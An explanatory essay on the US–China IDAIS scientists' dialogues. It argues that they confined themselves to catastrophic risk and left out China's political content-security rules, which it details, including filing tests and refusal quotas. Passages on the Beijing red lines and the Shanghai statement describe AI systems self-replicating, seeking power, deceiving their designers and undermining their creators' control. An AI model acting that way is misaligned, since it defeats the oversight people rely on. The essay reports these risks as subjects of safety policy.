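# Limiting US–China scientists' AI dialogues to catastrophic risk and leaving out political content

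## What are the US–China scientists' dialogues, and what is content security?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where scientists from China and Western countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and sign joint statements about them. The meetings began in October 2023. The statements concern catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. Such harm could come from people misusing an AI system, for example to build a weapon or attack a power grid, or from a system acting against human wishes.

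In China, the term "AI safety" also covers content security, which means keeping chatbot output within legal and political limits set by the state. Regulators require companies to do this, and under their rules a chatbot that argues for Taiwanese independence has a safety defect. The IDAIS statements do not address content security. The scientists may have been sensible to stick to what both sides fear, or their shared vocabulary may hide a real disagreement, as Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, has warned. Which view is right depends largely on what sort of meeting IDAIS is and what content security requires of companies in practice.

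### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings between rival countries by who attends. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the terms "track one" and "track two" in 1981. Track one means talks between governments, which the United States and China now hold on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September they had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

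A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of private experts, who may know officials well but speak for themselves. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, some officials also take part. Track II participants cannot bind a state, so the case for these meetings rests on slower effects. In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide hoped the meetings would spread concern about AI risks among people with influence over the technology and serve as a stepping stone to official cooperation.

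Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions in these unofficial dialogues to have closer ties to their government, on average, than the American participants had to theirs. They thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say and change how others interpreted their words. They did not consider it a reason to exclude anyone, and they cited the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the Cold War blocs met, as a precedent. The Soviet participants there were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

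IDAIS is a Track II dialogue. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran the event with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. The announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), said the aims included building a shared understanding of the risks and contributing to talks between governments. Fynn Heide, a co-author of the organisers' guide, and Conor McGurk helped to develop the first meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum started inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second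 half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Tsinghua AIR's account of the London meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), lists all five meetings so far: at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in 2025, and at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026.

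Other Track II channels on AI are older. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, run one that had reached its tenth round by July 2024. In *From Geneva*, a 2026 Brookings podcast episode, R. David Edelman drew on seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security to discuss topics including the two countries' shared worry about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks.

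### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection against accidents, and "security" usually means protection against people who intend harm. A translator from Chinese has to choose between them each time, and the choice affects what English readers think the text is about.

TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, gave its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) an English title that used the word "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy documents, used "safety" in most places instead. Its translators judged that TC260 mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, not deliberate abuse. Both translations are defensible, but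 neither would lead an English reader to expect that the first category of risk in the document is political.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese AI safety bodies by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment on a further sense of security. In Sheehan's reading, the Party's stock phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mainly to national security and the state's control over AI, and much less to whether the systems themselves work safely.

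The Chinese phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全, AI safety or AI security) covers both a model that helps a user build a weapon and a model that criticises the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory that co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, puts both kinds of problem in one category, "Safety and values", on its test platform, FlagEval. Some of the checks in this category would be familiar anywhere, such as whether a model produces material useful for a cyberattack or gives away private information. Others test whether the model "maliciously slanders the CCP" or produces content "harmful to the national image". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged that the American and British government institutes that test advanced AI would not recognise many of these categories as safety. The English term "AI safety" is also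 broad, covering problems from biased output to human extinction, but it does not normally include loyalty to a ruling party.

### The filing that a public model must pass

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important agency for content security. It is the country's main online censor and also one of its AI regulators, and a company needs its review before offering a generative AI product to the public. The procedure is called *beian* (备案), translated as "filing", but the CAC can use it to keep a model off the market. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* described the CAC as the agency most likely to block a model if China ever did so on safety grounds.

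The legal basis is the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on 10 July 2023. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Companies needed technical detail to follow them, and TC260 supplied it in a draft in October 2023 and a final technical document on 29 February 2024.

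That document tied the tests to the filing by requiring providers to submit a safety assessment report when they file. A provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. For each requirement, the report must give one of three results: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If the provider assesses itself, at least three responsible people must sign, including the company's legal representative. TC260 also requires a company that builds its service on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to choose one whose developer has already filed it.

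A national standard, which carries more authority than a technical document, then took over most of this material. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China released a draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), in May 2024. They issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and one of its stated uses is to support the filing system. The drafting organisations include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business, DeepSeek, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and Tsinghua University, where Zhang is a professor. Tsinghua's inclusion shows how close the institutions of content security are to those of the scientific dialogue, though it is not evidence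 that Zhang had any part in the drafting.

It is less clear how strictly the authorities apply all this. CSET's editors doubted that the more demanding measures could be enforced, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly and compete so fiercely.

### Thirty-one risks

The core of the standard is a list of 31 risks in five categories. The number of risks has not changed since the October 2023 draft.

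| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power; harm to the national image; separatism; terrorism; ethnic hatred; obscenity; false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 |
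| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property; disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to physical or mental health; defamation; breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

The list begins with "socialist core values," the Communist Party's official statement of public values. Much of the rest would look ordinary in a European or American rulebook, and even the first category includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion.

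Testing starts with the training data. Before a provider collects text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it must check a random sample. It may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks in the list. The provider repeats the check after collection, with the same 5% limit, and then filters everything that remains. At least 96% of items should be clean in a manual spot check of at least 4,000 items, and at least 98% in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data. TC260's February 2024 document also barred providers from training on anything that China's cybersecurity rules block.

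The provider then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider with a 2,000-question bank chooses the subjects of the other 870.

A separate test covers refusals, using two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first bank holds questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. The second holds questions it should answer, on China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. To pass, a company's chatbot therefore has to discuss politics acceptably rather than refuse whenever the subject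 comes up.

These numbers do not all have the same force. The 90% minimum for answers and the 5% maximum for bad data are in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the question bank sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix that its issuers marked "for reference".

### The sentence on long-term risks

The general provisions of the February 2024 document cover risks similar to those that concerned the IDAIS scientists. In them, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or to make biological or chemical weapons.

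The executive summary of *Chinese AISI Counterparts* places this language in "an initial draft" of the document, but it is also in the final text. The final text provides no way to check compliance. None of the 31 risks corresponds to the passage, and TC260 attached no question bank or pass mark to it.

The May 2024 draft of the national standard replaced the passage with an overview that names cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the key issues. The final standard of 2025 did not restore it, and does not mention biological or chemical weapons, AI that deceives people, or AI that copies itself. The issuers gave no reason in either text. TC260 may have decided that such risks belonged elsewhere, since its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 does name weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But before a launch, a company has most reason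 to study the texts written to support the filing, and these no longer mention the long-term risks, which they had previously mentioned without setting a test.

### Two questions, one standard

Suppose a user asks a Chinese chatbot to describe Taiwan's democratisation. The standard does not mention Taiwan, but the third risk in its first category is incitement of separatism, or "undermining national unity and social stability". Colville found a set of sample test questions that lists Taiwan's democratisation under this risk and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write the questions, and their makers marketed them as a supplement to it.

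Under the rule on refusals, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and it must answer all others. A neutral question about Taiwan's recent history is hardly extreme, so a provider is safer with a model that answers it within the permitted line. Colville got roughly that kind of answer from a model made by the Beijing company Zhipu, which replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and added praise for official initiatives. This was a small test, with three models and a couple of questions, but the answers are the kind that would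 do well against the two refusal banks.

Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. No item on the list mentions pathogens or weapons, but four general items could apply: endangering national security, promotion of terrorism, "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", and, in the fourth category, danger to another person's health. The model must refuse if the user announces a plan to kill people, because the question is then obviously extreme. It is much less clear that the refusal rule applies when the user asks the same question in technical terms without mentioning harm, and the default is to answer. The data rules don't help either, because a virology paper is neither illegal nor unhealthy and so passes the filter.

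The tests also give political content more weight than pathogens. In a bank of 2,000 questions, at least 400 must concern socialist core values, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model that failed only those 200 would score about 80%, below the required 90%. The provider doesn't have to include any questions about pathogens. If it wrote 20, about ten would be in the sample, and a model that failed only those ten could still score 99%.

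Chinese developers may still address biological risk, since they can test for more than the standard requires. The standard relies on filters and refusals, similar to the methods the scientists favour, but applies them to different content. In their London statement, the IDAIS signatories asked developers to train models to refuse dangerous biological requests and to filter the relevant knowledge out of training data.

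This difference is enough to explain why a Western scientist could sign a text about the second question but not the first, whatever reasons the organisers have given. An engineered virus would kill people in Boston and Beijing alike, and virologists can measure whether a model gives real help in making one without agreeing about politics. A Western scientist can therefore sign a text about that risk without compromising any principle. Whether an answer about Taiwan undermines national unity, however, depends on the claims of one government. A Western scientist who signed a text treating such answers as a safety failure would be endorsing the suppression of speech that is lawful, and often routine, in their own country. Chinese scientists would face the same obstacle with a text condemning that suppression, because signing it would mean publicly attacking rules that their own government enforces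 and that some of their own institutions helped to write.

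## What did the dialogues put on their agendas, and what did they leave out?

All five IDAIS meetings ended with a joint statement in English and Chinese. The four convenors, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, signed at Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London. The other signatories changed from one meeting to the next, and so did the danger the scientists put first.

### Oxford: uncontrolled development

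The Ditchley Park meeting of October 2023 took place shortly before the British government's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Nineteen people signed its statement, four of them from Chinese institutions: Yao and Zhang of Tsinghua, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The Western signatories included Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, one aim was to prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". The organisers had therefore put the most extreme risks on the agenda from the start.

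CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in both languages. The signatories called for global action to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from endangering humanity. "Frontier" systems are the most capable ones of their time. The signatories saw a near-term risk from malicious people, who could easily bypass the safety filters then in use. They wrote that frontier systems already produced "compelling misinformation" and might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether.

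Two other phrases come close to politics. The signatories wrote that even aligned AI systems, meaning those that do what their designers intend, "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". They did not say which institutions, and the sentence could apply equally to an elected parliament or the Chinese Communist Party. They also wanted advanced systems to conform to "appropriate norms and values" as well as to their designers' intent, but did not say whose norms and values.

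Their requests were more specific:

- Governments should require registration of any model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies.
- They should also monitor large data centres, keep track of AI incidents and make developers submit to independent audits.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.
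- A system that crosses a "red line" should be shut down at once, along with all its copies.

The signatories did not say what the red lines were. They took up that task at the next meeting.

### Beijing: five red lines

The second dialogue met on 10–11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum ran it with the Beijing Academy of AI, the laboratory whose test platform checks whether a model slanders the Communist Party. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists 25 signatories. The newcomers included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, head of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

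Several signatories came from companies. Zhang Peng is the founder and chief executive of Zhipu, whose model gave Colville the answer that Taiwan had no democratisation process. Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such companies are subject to the content-security rules, which the text does not mention.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories recalled how scientists and governments had worked together to avert nuclear war, then proposed a "non-exhaustive list" of red lines in AI development.

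| Red line | What no AI system should do | What falls outside the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. | Copying or improvement that people approve and help with |
| Power seeking | Take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | A company or government that uses AI to increase its own power |
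| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Conventional weapons, including autonomous ones; minor help |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Attacks that a person directs with AI as a tool; attacks that do little damage |
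| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other four lines | Deceiving the public about anything else |

The definitions of "power" and "deception" leave out most of the terms' political meaning. A chatbot that repeats state propaganda may deceive millions of people without crossing the red line on deception, which covers only misleading the system's designers or regulators. A police force that tracks dissidents with AI increases its own power, but the red line covers only the power of the AI system. The word "unduly" implies that some influence is acceptable, which might have led to a wider debate, but the signatories did not define it.

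Four of the five lines concern a system that acts on its own. Only the line on weapons covers ordinary misuse, where a person asks for help and the system gives it, and it makes no exception for governments.

The scientists called their five Beijing red lines "non-exhaustive" and did not declare other uses of AI acceptable. They promised to "build on this list" at later dialogues. In Venice, they referred back to the Beijing lines and called for more scientific consensus, but did not add a sixth line. In London, they did not use the term "red line".

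The signatories also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Countries would register large models and training runs and adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would decide whether countries had complied, and those that failed could lose access to global markets. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross a line.

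### Venice: a public good, and a former human rights commissioner

The Safe AI Forum held the third dialogue with the Berggruen Institute in September 2024, at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. According to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the dialogue's purpose was to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The list of signatories had grown to 33 and included Sam Bowman of the American AI company Anthropic, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator.

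IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) names two dangers, loss of human control and malicious use, but says little more about either. Most of the text concerns institutions. It proposes that national safety authorities meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger action.

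Developers of the most capable models would have to produce a "safety case" before release. The signatories defined this as a quantitative analysis, of the kind engineers already provide in other dangerous industries, that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited tests. A third proposal was for global funds to support independent research, partly to find ways for states to check one another's claims about AI.

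The signatories also asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from the contest over AI capabilities. This is the closest they came to limiting their subject. They excluded strategic rivalry and did not mention ideology.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, also signed in Venice, but the text does not contain the phrase "human rights". It mentions privacy only in a call for "privacy-preserving" ways to verify what developers and states say about their systems. The closest thing to a human rights provision is a suggestion that engineers should have an individual duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do. An engineer might cite such a duty when refusing to build a tool for repression, but the signatories offered it as a way to make safety checks more reliable.

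The timetable probably explains this. The scientists wrote the statement in the first part of the meeting and then presented it to a group of policy experts. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Robinson arrived with that group on the second day, so she seems to have endorsed a text others had already drafted. Her signature is evidence that someone with a career in human rights thought the narrow text worth supporting, but it is little evidence of whether she would have chosen the same limits.

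### Shanghai: AI that deceives its makers

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before the city's annual World AI Conference. The partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying among the signatories of what it calls the "Shanghai Consensus". The signatories also included Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has a stake in the series because its chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed.

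This statement dealt only with the risk of losing control of AI. The scientists said, and gave examples to show, that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They warned that more advanced systems might deceive people and escape control. Concordia AI saw the claim about current systems as the main change from the earlier statements, whose signatories had placed such risks mostly in the future.

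To address that concern, they asked developers to test advanced models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. They asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add protections afterwards.

As in Beijing, "deception" meant a system misleading the people responsible for it. The statement's Chinese title also refers to keeping advanced systems aligned and under human control.

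The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, covered a slightly wider range of risks in a framework it published with Concordia AI around the same time. The framework deals with severe risks from general-purpose models, most of which would have been familiar to the IDAIS signatories: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and collusion. But it also lists "persuasion and manipulation", which shows that the laboratory was willing to treat the manipulation of people as a severe risk. The laboratory set warning indicators and red lines for these risks and looked for signs that any of 18 leading models had crossed them.

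### London: attackers who are not states

In April 2026 the Safe AI Forum held the fifth dialogue in London with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), participants discussed how to stop "societal-scale harms" from AI-enabled attacks. The statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, is almost entirely about people who use AI to attack others.

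The signatories thought cyberattacks were the most urgent problem. Frontier systems could already do in hours coding work that took expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The signatories expected that within a year, "non-state actors" with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. A footnote in the English text defines these actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI.

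They expected biological attacks to follow the same pattern, but more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. By mid-2025 the systems could also help non-experts with some steps of actual laboratory work.

The requests are the most detailed in the series. On cyberattacks, the signatories wanted:

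- capability thresholds that trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay, under a legal compact and not just voluntary promises;
- early access for trusted defenders, so that they can repair flaws before a model reaches the wider public;
- identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, and continued monitoring for misuse;
- exchange of information about threats between the leading AI countries, which they said included the United States and China in particular.

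On biology, they asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and for restricting the most dangerous capabilities and datasets to approved researchers. They proposed graded oversight of AI models, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. For models whose developers release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they recommended research on filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

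The signatories mention loss of control once, in the final paragraph, where they say that events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about biology and about other risks to come, "including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". The whole Shanghai statement had been about loss of control nine months earlier.

The focus had certainly moved from AI escaping its makers' control to people misusing AI. The shift was uneven, since the Oxford signatories had already named terrorists and other malicious users, and the Shanghai meeting concentrated on control more than any meeting before it. The London signatories explained their focus on misuse by its urgency, as they thought cyberattacks were likely to cause significant damage within the year. The Shanghai and London meetings each had a single theme, so the London text may reflect the choice of theme more than a change of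 mind about the greatest danger.

By focusing on non-state attackers, the London signatories also left out attacks by governments. They described governments as the previous holders of dangerous capabilities and as the authorities who should now contain them. A hospital's computers fail the same way whether a criminal gang or an army attacks them, and the Beijing red line on cyberattacks had not distinguished between the two.

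### What is missing from the statements

The statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London never mention censorship, human rights, discrimination or political bias in AI systems, and they do not discuss governments that use AI to watch, silence or punish their own citizens. The word "surveillance" appears only in "biosurveillance", the monitoring of disease. Neither the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement nor Concordia AI's account of it mentions any of these subjects.

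There are a few partial exceptions. The Oxford signatories mentioned misinformation, but only as something AI systems could already produce. None of their recommendations specifically addressed it, and the Beijing, Venice and London texts don't mention it. The Oxford signatories also included a sentence about AI that disempowers existing institutions, but the later texts contain no equivalent.

The London statement contains the only clause on the privacy of ordinary users. The signatories recommended that developers carry out identity checks and monitor for misuse "with appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout". They recognised that these measures could intrude on users' privacy, but did not say which safeguards would be appropriate or whether they should also protect users from their own government.

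The scientists left out most of what people discuss as AI ethics, not just political content. The four texts have nothing on unemployment, copyright or the energy that data centres use. A rule of covering only harm that could be catastrophic would explain much of this. Such a rule would exclude a chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan, as well as one that recommends the wrong candidate for a job.

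The rule does not explain every omission, though. The scientists also passed over autonomous weapons and state cyberattacks, which could kill a great many people, and the possibility of a government using AI to make itself impossible to remove, which could do harm for generations. In each case the likely wrongdoer is a government, and the signatories rarely dealt with governments as possible users of dangerous AI, apart from the Beijing line on weapons. The Venice signatories wanted methods of verification because a state might lie about its AI systems, but the agenda left out what a state might do to its own people with those systems.

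### Lists drawn up in other company

Groups with a different membership have made different choices about which risks to include. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter from September 2025, asks governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". The Shanghai signatories had made nearly the same request two months earlier, but the letter's list of dangers includes disinformation, manipulation and systematic violations of human rights.

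The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, had a similarly wide agenda. The seventh edition, held in London on 4 December 2025 with 140 participants, included manipulation and human rights among its red-line domains. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran the event with the OECD and UNESCO and reported on it in *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026).

The Elders, a group of former political leaders that includes Robinson, provide the clearest contrast. On 27 March 2026, three weeks before the London dialogue, the group published a declaration by AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of state and government. Its Chinese version, The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), whose title calls on governments to manage AI in the public interest, lists human rights and the rule of law alongside war and the environment as areas for urgent action.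 The signatories said that AI was fuelling mass surveillance, discrimination and political disinformation, and that the scope of AI safety must widen to cover social, political and economic effects. They did not name the dialogues, but they were in effect arguing directly against an agenda as narrow as that of IDAIS.

Scientists who met in Singapore stayed much closer to the IDAIS agenda. Euronews (2025) reported that their first meeting, in 2025, drew representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sorts research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. It builds on an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chaired.

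The Singapore scientists organised their list by method, whereas the Beijing signatories had organised theirs by harm. Organising by method makes political disagreement easier to avoid, because researchers from both countries can agree that a technique is worth having without discussing what each government will use it for. A technique for testing whether a model obeys its specification, for example, works equally well whether the specification forbids helping with nerve gas or criticising the Party.

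A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed in July 2026. Its contributors argued that misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere, so even competitors gain from sharing "certain safety information". The report, available from Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has a separate section on assessing the risk of losing control. Researchers had evidently not dropped that subject, even though the London signatories had reduced it to a closing warning three months earlier.

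Chinese participation does not necessarily rule out mention of human rights or disinformation. Within days of the Oxford statement's publication, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit, accepting a wider list of risks than the scientists had. As *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) points out, the declaration acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control.

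Disinformation is also a regular theme of Chinese diplomacy. In October 2023, the month of the Oxford meeting, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), the government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion and spread false information. In April 2026, the month of the London meeting, China Daily reported on another initiative that listed false information and privacy leaks among the risks of AI.

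The first difficulty is defining disinformation. The Chinese government's 2023 text treats it as an offence by one country against another, along with interference in the other country's internal affairs, social system and social order. By that definition, an American chatbot that gave Chinese users an accurate history of Taiwan's elections might count as such an offence. The Elders' signatories group political disinformation with threats to human rights and the rule of law, and they name mass surveillance in the same passage.

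Both sides can sign a general declaration that mentions disinformation or human rights, because each can interpret the words in its own way. A red line leaves much less room for interpretation. The Beijing signatories had to specify whom an AI system must not deceive, and about what. To write a sixth red line on disinformation, they would have had to agree on which political claims are false, or at least on who decides.

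## Why did the organisers keep the agenda narrow?

Scientists have a good reason to avoid political content if they would have to agree on which political claims are true before finishing a text, but no IDAIS organiser or signatory appears to have given that reason in public. The explanations on record are more general. The organisers care most about extreme risks, and one of them has argued that a short agenda allows deeper discussion and that technical questions divide people less than political ones. It is plausible that the organisers drew up the agenda to avoid an argument about censorship, but this is an inference, and most of the agenda makes sense without it.

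The simplest explanation is that a narrow agenda fits the organisers' mission. According to the Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, the group wants global coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks" and benefits from AI that everyone shares. It would have little reason to hold a meeting about chatbot answers on Taiwan, even if every government agreed about them.

### One organiser's advice

The fullest argument for a narrow agenda is in the guide for organisers by Guest and colleagues, published on 31 October 2023, the same day CHAI announced the Oxford statement. Its co-author Heide had just helped develop the Oxford meeting, so the guide is good evidence of how one organiser was thinking. However, it offers general advice and does not explain the choices made for IDAIS.

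The organisers wanted an unofficial dialogue between people from American and Chinese institutions, most of them AI researchers. It would deal only with catastrophic or existential risks from "alignment failures", in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They thought that covering every possible harm from AI would leave time to discuss each one only superficially. They did not consider other risks unimportant, and they hoped other dialogues would cover them.

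The organisers also wanted technical sessions because technical problems more often have clear "right answers" that people can work towards together, while political disagreements tend to be intractable. They hoped the narrow agenda would also prepare for a wider one, since researchers who had worked together on a technical problem would find later talks about policy easier.

Guest and colleagues' third suggestion was that facilitators might ask participants to set broader disagreements aside, which diplomats call bracketing. Their examples were disagreements about the role of the United States and China and about the relationship between them. They expected bracketing these to be worthwhile often, but called it "a difficult trade-off" because the questions are important. They did not mention censorship, human rights or rules on political content, though a facilitator could easily apply the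 same advice to those topics.

Two of their warnings would narrow an agenda further. The authors warned against dwelling on military uses of AI, because people often treat national security as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They feared that participants might go home more interested in building powerful systems than in making them safe, and said they had repeatedly seen talk of large-scale AI risk have this effect. They also warned against conversations that might look like unauthorised foreign policy, which could provoke officials and damage the participants' influence at home.

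The warning about military uses may explain why the IDAIS statements say so little about autonomous weapons and state cyberattacks, since a discussion of either would soon turn to what the American and Chinese militaries are doing.

The guide is less helpful on political content because it recommends a narrower scope than IDAIS adopted. It treats the misuse of AI as a separate risk that this kind of dialogue would leave to others. IDAIS included misuse from its first meeting, and the London meeting was almost entirely about it. Misuse raises the question of political content because someone has to decide which requests a model should refuse. A dialogue confined to AI systems with unintended goals might never have reached that question. Once the IDAIS organisers had included misuse, they needed some other way to separate a request for help with a virus from a request for an essay on Taiwan,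 and they appear to have used the severity of the harm.

### The evidence behind the advice

Guest and colleagues drew on three kinds of knowledge and were frank about the weaknesses of each.

The organisers began with past events that had brought together people from rival countries to reduce the dangers of a powerful technology. Their search was not systematic and produced three main cases: the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons; the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for combining DNA from different sources; and a series of AI ethics workshops that has brought together Eastern and Western participants since 2019. The last two are weak matches. By the organisers' count, only 12 of Asilomar's 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies, and six of those 12 came from Switzerland. The workshops did not focus on catastrophic risk.

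They then turned to handbooks by experienced organisers of Track II talks, which deal mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country. One of the methods they borrowed, the "problem-solving workshop", doesn't obviously favour leaving out political content. It is meant to get the parties to stop repeating their positions and work out together what is causing their dispute. A workshop on content security might have Chinese and Western scientists explain to one another why their governments define safety so differently.

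They also relied on their own reasoning and their experience in AI governance, but admitted that they had little experience with safety dialogues.

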